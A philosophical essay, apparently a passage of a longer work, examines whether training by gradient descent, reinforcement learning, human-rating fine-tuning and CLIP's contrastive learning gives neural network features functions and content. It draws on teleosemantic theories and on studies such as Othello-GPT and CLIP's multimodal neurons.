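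Millikan also allows for derived functions, which a new trait gets from the mechanism that produced it. If a chameleon's skin produces a pattern that no chameleon has had before, the pattern is still for camouflage, because the mechanism that produced it is for producing camouflage. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reports a complaint by the philosopher Krohs that Millikan's theory can't give functions to new traits because selection has never acted on them, but a derived function only requires selection to have acted on the mechanism. Engineers have kept using gradient descent because it produces networks with low error, so a network's features might have the derived function of helping to reduce error. That does little to show that any feature has the function of detecting mugs. Garson has a related worry about the brain, where a region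 that recognises written words might derive its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating, or just for tracking correlations.

### Does it matter that the changes are directed?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection in which weights that reduce prediction error tend to stay. They note that natural selection acts on random mutations, while gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. They think this difference is irrelevant to teleosemantics, because either process creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

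Minimising something is not enough to give a thing a function. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley also minimises something, and it has no function of being at the bottom. A better reason to think that training can give functions is that in training, as in natural selection, a thing's effects help to explain why it is there. The weight in the example grew because the mug feature's effect on the output brought the output closer to the label, whereas the ball is not at the bottom because of any effect of its being there.

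Training a neural network takes many steps, so by the end, what a weight has actually done is part of why it has its present value. Each new value affects the next output, and further corrections will change it if it makes the error worse. This answers the objection that natural selection favours a trait for what earlier instances of it actually did, whereas gradient descent moves a weight to a value that the network has never tried. But a weight with no effect on the output persists because its gradient is zero, not because of anything it did, so it has no function.

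One could also train the same network by making small random changes to its weights and keeping those that reduce the error, with occasional exceptions. If the changes are small enough and the exceptions follow a suitable rule, the network takes the same path as in gradient descent, apart from some random jitter. It would be strange if the mug feature had a function after one procedure but not the other. Someone who thinks functions depend on history can't reject this difference just because it is strange, since on their view two identical organs can differ in function. But they would have to explain why the randomness matters, and it plays no part in explaining why the feature is there or what would count as a mistake.

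Garson's work on the brain contains a stronger version of the worry. He contrasts selection among synapses with "neural construction", in which the brain strengthens or grows connections where activity requires them. He describes construction as directed and denies that it is a form of selection. Gradient descent looks more like construction than like the pruning of a random surplus. However, Garson does not think that selection requires random variants, so directed growth followed by competitive elimination would still be selection. Construction lacks the retention of some synapses over others in the same population, so the objection depends on whether weights or features form a population.

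### Learning from feedback

On Shea's theory, learning from feedback can give a system functions without any population. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains that Shea names particular processes because a broader definition would count effects that aren't functions. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever effect explains its persistence. By that definition, if a hose leaked poisonous gas that overcame everyone who came to mend it, the leak would wrongly be said to have the function of poisoning people. Learning from feedback belongs on Shea's list because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can bring about the same outcome in varied conditions.

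Butlin extends this to machines, arguing that training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. In both selection and learning, he says, something with modifiable features receives inputs from an environment and produces outputs, and feedback from the environment determines which features stay. What gets modified is a population in evolution and a single system in learning. Butlin admits that the parallel isn't perfect, but it doesn't depend on whether the modifications are random.

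Garson can fairly complain that a list is less satisfying than a single principle, but Shea's list gives a clearer answer for neural networks. It is harder to say what the feedback favoured. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that current language models have serious trouble meeting teleosemantics' requirement for a history of selection, but it still concludes that the features of a model trained only to predict text represent which words occur together.

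### What the makers intended

A network is also an artefact. A corkscrew is for pulling corks because somebody made it for that, and we don't usually look for its function in a history of competition between corkscrews. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes a similar account of AI, on which a system has a "deployment function" of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A component's function is then whatever it does that contributes to the system's deployment function.

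The philosopher Hurshman objected in 2024 that engineers don't know what the parts of a trained network do and so can't have intended them to do it. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so forming plates is arguably what those minerals are for. In the same way, a feature in a robot's network could have the function of detecting mugs if that is how it helps the robot do its job.

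Garson points out that a theory of representation is circular if it rests on intentions, since intentions are themselves representations. So intentions can't be the source of all content. The circularity is less of a problem if only machines get their content from intentions, because human intentions could have got theirs from evolution and learning. A machine's content would then derive from ours. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly argues that a language model's outputs can be true or false because of the intentions behind the model's design.

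Butlin distinguishes an artefact's proper function, the intended performance that guided its production or modification, from an expedient function, a use that had no influence on its form. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint, but this is only an expedient function if no one had tins in mind when designing it. Butlin thinks that only proper functions determine content.

Suppose a company trains a network to sort pictures for a photo library, and a factory later installs a copy of it in a robot that picks up mugs. In the library, the network's mug feature should respond to a photograph of a mug. In the factory, the same response makes the robot grasp at paper. On Butlin's view, picking up mugs is only an expedient function of this network, so the feature is not mistaken about the photograph. If deployment functions determine content, the feature is mistaken in the factory and correct in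 the library, although both copies have the same weights.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* treats this sensitivity to use as an advantage, because people who study the insides of networks usually want to know why a system succeeds or fails at its present job. That is a good reason to ask how well the feature serves the factory, but a weaker reason to say that the feature became about something else on the day of the sale, when nothing had changed in how it works or why it exists. If the factory kept training the network on the results of its grasps, the new use would start to shape the network, and could become a proper function even on Butlin's view.

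The designers' aims may also differ from what the training signal rewards. Suppose engineers want a mug detector, but in their labelled images every mug, and nothing else, stands on a blue cloth. Gradient descent may then produce a feature that responds to blue cloth. On a selected-effect theory, the feature's function is to detect blue cloth, because doing so reduced the error. It therefore works properly when it responds to a blue cloth with no mug on it. But the engineers' intention guided the production of the network, so on Butlin's definition the network as a whole plausibly has the proper function of detecting mugs, and performs it badly. Similarly, blunt knives made by a badly adjusted machine would still be for cutting.

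These verdicts are compatible. The intention explains why the network exists and why someone labelled the mugs, but not why this feature responds to cloth. The network fails to detect mugs because one of its parts successfully detects cloth. Deployment functions lead to much the same result if the robot works among blue cloths, because the feature then contributes by responding to cloth. In a kitchen without blue cloths, the feature contributes nothing and so has no deployment function.

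### AlexNet and DQN

Butlin tests Dretske's later theory on two well-known networks. Dretske proposed three conditions for an output of type B to be an action:

1. internal states of type R correlate with some feature E of the environment;
2. the system learns to produce B when it is in R; and
3. it learns this partly because R correlates with E.

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets all three. In training, it receives an image and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. The training program then supplies the correct label, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. Some pattern of activity in the network comes to correlate with images of pandas and to cause the output "panda". Training preserves the weights that connect this pattern to the output because the pattern occurs when the image is of a panda, much as w grew in the earlier example.

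Butlin intends this as an objection, because Dretske's conditions were supposed to pick out agents. AlexNet performs the function of classifying images, but it has no more of a goal than a heart has. Its lack of goals is no reason to deny that its states have detection functions. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning, but AlexNet seems to be both. Dretske's conditions don't determine how far out into the world E lies, though. Butlin describes the pattern as correlating with images of pandas, and one could argue as before about whether it detects the animal or the picture.

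The other network, DQN, reached human-level performance at Atari video games in 2015. Its inputs are the pixel values of the game screen, its outputs are joystick movements, and its reward is the change in the score. No one tells it which movement was correct. Instead it estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and learning moves this estimate in the direction of the temporal-difference error:

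R + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a).

R is the reward the action just brought, and s' is the state it led to. Q(s', a') is the estimated value of the best action available there. The discount factor γ, normally between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The last term, Q(s, a), is the old estimate for the action just taken. The error is positive when things turn out better than this estimate.

Suppose a game character stands at the foot of a ladder. A coin worth 1 point lies beside the character, a key worth 10 is at the top of the ladder, and taking either one ends the round. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate by half the error. The first time the character climbs, there is no reward and the top of the ladder has no estimated value yet, so the error is 0. Taking the key then gives an error of 10, which raises the estimate for that action to 5. On the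 next climb the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for climbing rises to 2.25. The estimate for taking the coin can never exceed 1, so DQN would now favour the ladder, although climbing it has never itself earned a point.

DQN learns to exploit the effects of its outputs on its later inputs, and Butlin argues that this makes it an agent with goals. AlexNet can't learn to do this, because the next image it receives in training doesn't depend on its output. Butlin also considers a network that learns to mimic a system like DQN from labelled examples of its moves. The mimic might behave in exactly the same way, but it would not be an agent, because the consequences of the moves played no part in its learning. DQN stays an agent when engineers stop training it, since its outputs still result from the right kind of history. If functions work in the same way, a network can keep its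 detection functions after it has stopped learning.

### Which differences between training methods matter

Training can give a network functions on Shea's theory and on Dretske's 1988 theory. Garson's generalised theory might be extended to allow this, if features compete for something. On Millikan's theory, a network's features could have derived functions, though perhaps only the function of reducing error. If the makers' intentions confer functions, training matters because it is how the makers carry out those intentions. Training need not matter at all if deployment functions are enough.

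Gradient descent makes directed changes to the weights of both AlexNet and DQN, so this can't distinguish them. For historical theories of function, the more important difference is what the training signal depended on. AlexNet's error depended on labels that people had attached to pictures, while DQN's reward depended on what happened in a game after it acted. A detection function doesn't also require a system's outputs to affect its later inputs. Suppose a robot gets one attempt to grasp a mug, receives a reward if it succeeds, and then starts again with a new scene that the attempt did not affect. Butlin would not count it as an agent, for the same reason that he excludes systems that only learn which of several slot machines pays best. But its reward would still have depended on whether there was a mug in its gripper.

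## What does predicting text alone select for?

The basic training of a language model never depends on whether there is a mug in anybody's gripper. For a text of T tokens, the average error is

L = −(1/T) Σ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and q is the probability that the model gave to it on the basis of the tokens before it. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token actually follows a given context.

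Suppose that when people write "the capital of Australia is", the next word is "Canberra" 80 per cent of the time and "Sydney" 20 per cent of the time. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average error of 0.50, using natural logarithms. A model that gives "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 is more accurate about Australia, but its average error is 0.93. Gradient descent would push the second model towards repeating the mistake about as often as people make it.

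Writers name most capital cities correctly, so a model that learns what people write about Australia also learns a lot of correct information about Australia. In Sober's terms, there may be selection *for* information about words but only selection *of* information about the world. Philosophers disagree about whether there is also selection *for* information about the world.

### Words or the things they stand for

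Butlin argued in 2021 that what the parts of a system represent depends on what the whole system is for. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has the function of continuing a text in a probable way. This requires information about which words have appeared, in what order, and which words tend to follow them. Butlin concluded that GPT-3 can represent the words "skin", "red" and "rash", but not skin, redness or rashes.

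A chatbot for medical triage would take in and produce only text, just like GPT-3, but its success would depend on the patient's health. It would ask a patient questions, infer a likely diagnosis and recommend what to do. It would probably do this by building up a record of the patient's condition, which might include a red patch of skin on the calf. Whether the recommendation is right would probably depend on whether the record is accurate, so Butlin thinks the record would represent the patient's skin.

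GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in one trivia test without any helpful context. If it names Richard I as the king of England before John, this might be because it represents that John succeeded Richard, or because it represents that sentences saying so are common. Butlin prefers the second explanation, partly because we would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions too. Starting to use GPT-3 as a doctor would not change this, since on Butlin's view that would be only an expedient function.

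The triage chatbot gets its function from what its makers intended. A theory that appeals to learning from feedback would require us to know how they trained it. If they trained it only to imitate transcripts of nurses, its errors depended on the nurses' words. If they adjusted it according to whether later examinations confirmed its diagnoses, rashes shaped it more directly.

Butlin admits that inferring the content of a system's parts from the function of the whole is uncertain. One reason is that a system can achieve one thing by keeping track of another. Natural selection favours frogs that reproduce, but the signal that makes a frog snap represents food, not offspring. Similarly, a text predictor might have features that represent something other than text, if those features helped it predict text.

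### Predicting the moves of a game

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this sometimes happens, though more tentatively than they argue for their other conclusions. Their main example is a network trained on moves from a board game.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A simple record of a game lists the squares the players chose but not which discs changed colour, so a reader has to work out the position from the moves.

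Kenneth Li and colleagues used a program to generate 20 million games of Othello by choosing legal moves at random. They then trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in each game, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on games that began with that move.

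The researchers next trained a small network, called a probe, to classify each square as empty, black or white from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The best probe misclassified fewer than 2 per cent of squares. A probe trained the same way on a network with random weights misclassified roughly a quarter. Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activities, did badly at first. Researchers later found that these also work well when trained to classify discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by whether they are black.

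A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's activity. In the middle of a game, they altered it until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then let the rest of the network run. If the network used this activity as a record of the board, its predictions should then match the legal moves in the altered position. The predictions had about 0.1 errors on average, compared with about 2.7 without the change. The method worked even for positions that no legal sequence of moves can produce.

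*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes this work and a follow-up study as perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models develop models of the world. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* repeated the test with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

It is fairly clear why training produced these features. If all legal moves are equally likely, then once we know the position and whose turn it is, the earlier moves tell us nothing more about the next one:

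Pr(next move | position and earlier moves) = Pr(next move | position).

At the start of a game there are four legal moves, so the lowest possible average error is log 4, or about 1.4. A model that spread its probability over all 60 vacant squares would have an error of log 60, or about 4.1. To keep its error low throughout a game, a network has to compute which moves are legal, and this depends on where the discs are. The board features therefore pass the use test.

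The correction test is harder to apply because the moves determine the position, so the same list of moves could not have left the discs anywhere else. There were also no physical discs, since a program generated the games. A sceptic can say that the features only track a complicated property of the list. The interventions did separate the position from the list, and the predictions followed the position. But the interventions took place after training, so they did not influence which features training kept.

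Someone who follows a chess game by reading the moves in a newspaper is thinking about the position, not the newsprint. A position in a game seems to be something that can be represented, even without a physical board. If so, Othello-GPT shows that text prediction can select for content that is not about tokens. But it is weak evidence that text prediction can select for content about physical objects such as mugs, because no list of words determines whether there is a mug on the shelf in the way that a list of moves determines a position.

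### From games to ordinary language

Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim for much the same reason. They think that predicting text selects for features that track the source of the text only where this is the most efficient way to predict it, and they find this most plausible in domains with strict formal rules. In ordinary writing, what comes next also depends on the writer's purposes, mistakes and inventions. Let w stand for a possible state of the world. The probability of the next word is then

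Pr(next word | text) = Σ Pr(next word | w and text) × Pr(w | text),

where the sum runs over all the possible states. A model could reach this number by estimating which states are likely, or it could reach the same number from associations between words. The error depends on the number and not on how the model arrived at it. In Othello the sum has a single term, because the text leaves only one possible position.

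Researchers also disagree about whether a feature in a language model carries information about mugs or rain at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it does, because what people write depends partly on how the world is. They compare a model to most people who talk about enriched uranium, who have never been near any and rely on what others have told them. Iwan Williams objects in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that people constantly use words for things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is not a very good sign that there is a coconut nearby.

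Williams examines a different kind of link, in which the structure of a model's activity partly resembles the structure of what the words describe. In some language models, for example, words for similar colours produce similar activity. Researchers have found comparable arrangements for places and dates. Such correspondences are easy to find, however, and may result only from how people use words. If people use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts, a network that has learned only these patterns of use will also reflect, to some extent, how similar the colours are.

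Williams argues that a correspondence gives a system content only if the system exploits it. The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal structure, and the match between this structure and the world must help to explain why the system succeeds. Williams describes an experiment that provides some evidence of sensitivity. When a model was asked about the capital of Poland, one of its layers added a particular vector to the activity, and the model then answered "Warsaw". When researchers added the same vector to the activity for other countries, it often moved the model towards their capitals, for example from China to Beijing, but it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

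Whether the match with the world explains the model's success depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" is then a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but correct if its task is to predict the next word, because people still write "Warsaw". Williams decides which task the model has by looking at its training. Text prediction does not discourage a false continuation when it is the most probable one, so the task of a model with no other training is to predict words.

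A model trained only to predict text could still have features that represent geography. It might predict what somebody ignorant of geography would write by starting from the correct capital and adjusting the answer. Or it might rely directly on which names occur together. Williams suggests testing this with countries that are mentioned more often with another city than with their capital. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". An experimenter could shift the arrangement of activity in a layer closer to the real relations between countries and capitals, or closer to the statistics of the words, and see which change improves the model's predictions more.

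The nearest experiment Williams knows of is by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to find directions in a model's activity that correspond to latitude and longitude. Pushing the activity away from a city's coordinates made the model noticeably worse at saying which country the city was in, while pushing it towards them helped only a little. Williams cautions that Chen and colleagues counted true answers as successes, although the models had learned only to predict text. Williams adds that they did not try shifting the activity towards or away from the statistics of place names, which might have made as much difference.

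If the full comparison favored geography, the model's match with the real map would help to explain its success, which is roughly what Shea's theory requires. Anyone who applies the correction test strictly would still be unconvinced, because training would have produced the same feature if Poland had moved its capital without writers noticing.

### When people rate the answers

Companies seldom release a language model that has only learned to predict text. They usually fine-tune it first, which means training it further for a more specific purpose, and they often use people's judgements of its answers to do so. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this their most straightforward case. In their simplified example, judges compare two answers to the same question and choose the one that contains more truth and less falsehood. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model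 to lower the error

L = −log σ(β[r(A) − r(B)]),

where A is the answer that the judge preferred and B is the other one. Here r is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer is now than it was before fine-tuning, β is a positive constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The error falls as the model comes to favour A over B.

This formula contains no facts about the world, but facts influence which answer is A. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that success now depends on whether the answers agree with the facts, so training keeps internal states because they carry information about the facts. Williams similarly holds that fine-tuning on human judgements can give a model the task of answering truthfully. Once the judges hear about Kraków, they will reject "Warsaw", even if it is still the answer in most of the world's text.

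Accuracy ratings can only make a model sensitive to information that the prompt contains or that the model has already absorbed from text. If the question is whether it is raining in Leeds now, a judge in Leeds can look out of the window, but nothing in the model's input varies with the rain.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks fine-tuning too marginal a procedure to make the difference between having content and lacking it, but there is a separate doubt about what the ratings depend on. According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, fine-tuning redirects a model's features from the statistics of words to human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings. Until the judges hear about Kraków, they will go on rewarding "Warsaw". Once we know what a judge believes, the facts tell us nothing more about the rating:

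Pr(rating | belief and fact) = Pr(rating | belief).

The pixel pattern screens off the mug from the robot's feature in the same way, and few philosophers conclude from this alone that vision represents only pixels. So the equation alone can't settle the matter. It also matters how the judges form their beliefs. If a judge checks each answer against a map, the corrections depend more closely on geography than if the judge relies on memory, and a judge who shares a common misconception won't correct it. Rewards that a program computes need not depend on anyone's beliefs about the particular answer. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that a system need not represent the world to be competent about it, at least where understanding is concerned. If that is right, a model's good answers are not enough to show that its features are about the world.

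Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a language model gets its connection with the world from the people who rate it. A frog needs the flies that its states represent, and it goes hungry if it snaps at shadows instead. A language model receives only a number that reflects the opinion of a rater, who is the one in contact with the world, about a piece of text. Cojocariu accepts that this is real selection but thinks it selects for text that satisfies people.

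Being corrected by someone else can't be the whole problem, because a dog can learn to find drugs from a handler who knows where they are and rewards it with treats for finding them. The drugs are of no use to the dog, but it would be odd to deny that it detects them. But the dog smells the drugs, while a language model receives only words about them. Cojocariu also makes this point: a frog's fly detector stops responding when the fly is removed, whereas a model's features for fire developed without any fire present.

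Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take a language model to Mars. As they get used to weaker gravity and an unbreathable atmosphere, their words for weight and weather start to change, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. This shows that the model doesn't adjust to its new surroundings, but not that its states are only about text. A settler who slept through the voyage might make the same suggestion on waking, and we would say that this person had a false belief about what was outside, since a state must have some content to be out of date.

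Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives another argument against the idea that fine-tuning determines whether a model refers to things in the world. Suppose a model is so good that fine-tuning leaves all its parameters unchanged. It would be identical to a copy that nobody had fine-tuned, yet on that view only the fine-tuned model would refer to things in the world. Søgaard finds this absurd, especially since developers copy and back up models all the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept consequences of this kind. They imagine a model that, by an extraordinary coincidence, reaches the same parameters through text prediction alone as another model reached with fine-tuning, and they say that it would lack whatever content the other model got from the ratings. One could add that in Søgaard's case the judges approved of the fine-tuned model's answers, which helps explain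 why its parameters stayed the same, while nobody tested the copy. The two models therefore have different histories, although knowing this would not help anyone predict what either model will do next.

As with the robot whose supervisor checks its reports of mugs, Neander's theory is easier to satisfy here than Millikan's and Papineau's, provided that a capital city can cause activity in a network through what people write about it. Millikan and Papineau would ask whether the later parts of the network are for producing true answers or approved ones. If the judges sometimes check the facts and correct themselves, that is some reason to say that those parts are for producing true answers. Where the judges never discover their mistake, nothing in the training history favours the true answer over the approved one, and it is disputed whether the cases they did check settle what the features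 are for in the rest.

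## Does learning from paired images and text reach the things pictured?

Someone who photographs a mug and captions the picture "my new mug" can usually see the mug, while someone rating a chatbot's answer about mugs may not have one in sight. Light reflected from the captioned mug also produced the picture. Training on captioned photographs therefore seems to connect a network more directly to mugs than training on text alone. How much more directly depends on how the training program uses the captions.

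### How CLIP learns

The best-known network of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet.

The training program takes a batch of N image-caption pairs at a time. The encoders compute N image vectors and N text vectors, and the program scales each to length 1. It then computes the similarity sᵢⱼ of every image i to every caption j, which is 1 if their vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Of these N² similarities, only N belong to real pairs.

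Each image now serves as a multiple-choice question about which of the N captions came with it. The probability that the network gives to caption j is

q(caption j | image i) = exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ).

Here τ, the temperature, is a positive number that training also adjusts. When it is small, a slight difference in similarity makes a large difference in probability. Each caption likewise serves as a question about which of the N images it came with, and the error averages over both kinds of question:

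L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [log q(caption i | image i) + log q(image i | caption i)].

Suppose a batch contains only three pairs, the temperature is 0.1, and the similarities are these:

| | "a blue mug" | "a sleeping dog" | "a bicycle by a wall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a mug | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Photograph of a dog | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Photograph of a bicycle | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

For the photograph of the mug, dividing the scores by 0.1 gives 3, 1 and 2, whose exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4. The right caption therefore gets a probability of 20.1/30.2, or 0.67. The error over all six questions is 0.42, compared with log 3, or 1.10, for a network that gives all three options equal probability.

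Gradient descent then adjusts both encoders. It pulls this photograph towards its own caption in proportion to 1 − 0.67, or 0.33, and pushes it away from the bicycle caption in proportion to 0.24 and from the dog caption in proportion to 0.09. The push away from the bicycle caption is stronger because the network came closer to confusing the mug with the bicycle.

Each of CLIP's training batches contained 32,768 image-caption pairs. A network could sort the three photographs above by telling fur from metal and glaze, but a batch this large will usually include several captions about cups, bowls and other mugs. To find the right caption for the mug, the network needs features that vary with much finer differences.

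Training counts a caption as wrong for a photograph if it came with a different one, even if the caption is true of both. Suppose two photographs in a large batch both show a blue mug on a desk, and their captions are "a blue mug" and "mug on a desk". Each caption is true of both photographs, but training still pushes each photograph away from the other one's caption.

### Models that answer in words

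CLIP scores how well a picture and a text go together, but it can't write an answer to a question. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, mention two ways to build models that can. In late fusion, engineers attach an image encoder to a language model that has already learned from text. In early fusion, a single model learns from a mixture of text, images and combinations of the two.

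With late fusion, a small extra network usually converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process as if they stood for words. Further training then lowers the usual error for predicting text, except that the prediction now also depends on the image:

L = −(1/T) Σ log q(xₜ | image, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The error in this kind of training depends on how much probability the model gave to the words that a person or program supplied for the image. There are no mismatched captions to push away. If engineers keep the language model's parameters fixed at this stage, training changes only the parts that feed the image into it. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that models of this kind, such as Flamingo and LLaVA, inherit their connection with the world from the language model.

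A model trained by early fusion may also have to predict pieces of images. Half a picture of a mug is good evidence about the other half, so the model can lower its error by learning that mugs have handles and cast shadows. But it is still predicting the rest of a recorded file. All three kinds of training therefore compare one part of a record with another. CLIP is the simplest case for asking whether such a comparison can give a feature the function of detecting mugs.

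### Is there anything to get right beyond the match?

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, such as predicting the next token, from any ultimate function, a broader task that the model performs by doing so. They see no obvious way for contrastive training to give CLIP an ultimate function that involves the world. CLIP succeeds when it pairs an image with the right caption, and its training sets no clear standard of success beyond that match. They conclude that a language model trained only on text and human ratings may have internal states about mugs, while a network trained on millions of photographs may not.

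Coelho Mollo and Millière seem to apply a double standard. They tentatively allow that a network trained on lists of Othello moves represents the board, because keeping track of the board is the most efficient way to predict the next move. Recognising mugs is presumably the most efficient way to match photographs of mugs with their captions, so why doesn't CLIP represent mugs for the same reason?

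In Othello, a list of moves determines where the discs are, but a grid of pixel values doesn't determine whether a mug was in front of the camera. It determines, more or less, what the picture looks like a picture of. So the comparison with Othello supports the claim that CLIP has features for what a picture shows, in the sense in which a drawing can show a mug that never existed. This claim is stronger than saying that CLIP has features for pixel patterns, since no simple pattern is common to all pictures of mugs, but weaker than saying that it has features for mugs themselves.

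Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider whether pictures give a network more direct access to some properties than words do. A photograph of a round plate, taken from above, contains a round outline, but the word "round" is not round. This is a good reason to think that CLIP can have features for shapes in pictures. It is a weaker reason to think that CLIP can have features for the things pictured, because a large plate far away can have the same outline as a small one nearby.

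### The case for a common cause

The best argument that CLIP's features are about things is that CLIP learns to match photographs with captions using information that both contain, and they share information largely because both depend on the same scene. Electrical noise in the camera affects only the photograph, and the writer's spelling affects only the caption, so a feature that tracked either would not help to match them.

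Information theory makes this more exact. The mutual information between two things measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Averaged over many batches, the mutual information between CLIP's image vectors and its text vectors is at least

log N − L.

If the batch of three were typical, this would be 1.10 − 0.42 = 0.68. A network can therefore reach a low error only if its vectors carry information that images and captions share. Information found in only one of them does not lower the error, so contrastive training works against purely proximal features, such as one for the grain of a particular sensor.

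Dretske's argument from many routes also seems to apply. CLIP receives pictures of mugs from different angles and in different light, with captions that mention mugs, cups or morning coffee. Mugs are the obvious common source of these pictures and captions, so CLIP does well on the variation test, at least for kinds of things.

Captions can even correct a network about things a picture doesn't show. Some bakers make cakes that look just like mugs. If a baker captions a photo of one "lemon cake", training penalizes a network that would have matched the picture with "mug". The baker knew something that the picture did not reveal, so the correction depended on the cake itself.

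Some evidence for a common cause comes from networks that learn from only one kind of data. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a comparison by Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard of 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. A linear mapping, which can rotate and stretch an arrangement of vectors but can't bend it, could convert the vectors of one kind of model into those of the other fairly precisely. The correspondence was closer for larger models. Merullo and colleagues trained a linear mapping from an image model into the input of a language model, which could then often caption pictures accurately. Since these models learned from different data, the similarity may come from the world that both sets of data describe.

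In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data are converging on a single statistical model of reality. One of their tests used about a thousand captioned images to measure how much image models and language models agree about which items are most alike. A score of 1 would mean that two models pick the same nearest neighbours for every item. The scores reached about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this is a strong or weak resemblance. The test is also fairly coarse, because two models can agree without sharing much detail. Among a thousand assorted pictures, the nearest neighbour of a mug might be a teapot. Among millions, it would be another mug, and the models would have to agree about which one.

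Even a perfect correspondence would not by itself show what the vectors are about, as with the arrangement of colour words in language models. Some of the similarity between the models may also be due to people photographing and writing about the same things, the ones that interest them.

### Pictures of pictures

In the common-cause argument, the mug affects both the photograph and the caption, but it may affect the caption only through the photograph. If the writer has seen only the picture, the caption adds no information about the mug beyond what the picture contains, so it can't correct the network where the picture is misleading. The baker's caption could correct the network because the baker had seen the cake. Captions on the internet presumably include both kinds, and the training error is calculated the same way for each.

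A harder problem is that a caption often suits a picture of a picture equally well. "A blue mug" is a natural caption for a photograph of a poster of a blue mug, and a network that responded only to real mugs would be worse at matching that caption to the photograph than one that also responded to the poster. The internet is full of drawings, advertisements, toys and game scenes with captions that name what they show. In all these cases, the look of a thing occurred in training without the thing itself, and training favoured features that responded anyway. The separation test therefore counts against the claim that CLIP has the function of detecting mugs.

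Some captions include words like "poster" or "drawing", so training can lead the network to represent the medium. But the network can do this with separate features while its mug feature still responds to posters of mugs. Training would favour a mug feature that doesn't respond to posters only if many captions indicated that no mug was present, such as "this is only a poster", and people rarely write captions like that.

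Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found out what many of the single units, or neurons, in CLIP's image encoder respond to. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it most, used gradient descent to generate images that activated it strongly, and recorded which written words had the same effect. They could interpret 76 per cent of a sample of 50 neurons.

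In 2005, neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, sketches of her and an image of her written name. CLIP has neurons that respond to the same three kinds of image for public figures such as the singer Lady Gaga. Another of its neurons responds to people in Spider-Man costumes, comics about the character and the written word "spider". Researchers studying CLIP hand-labelled about 650 images for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90 per cent of the images that activated it most strongly were related to Trump. It responded more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence.

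CLIP's neurons for Lady Gaga and Spider-Man respond in much the same way and come from the same training, so it is natural to look for the same explanation of both. That explanation can't be a causal chain that starts from the person. Lady Gaga is a common cause of the photographs, drawings and mentions of her, but Spider-Man doesn't exist and so can't have caused any of his. Goh and colleagues compare these neurons to features that track the topic of a text. A neuron that responds to the colour yellow also responds to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". If its function were to detect yellow things, responding to these words would be a mistake, since the letters needn't be yellow. But the response is useful for finding captions on the topic.

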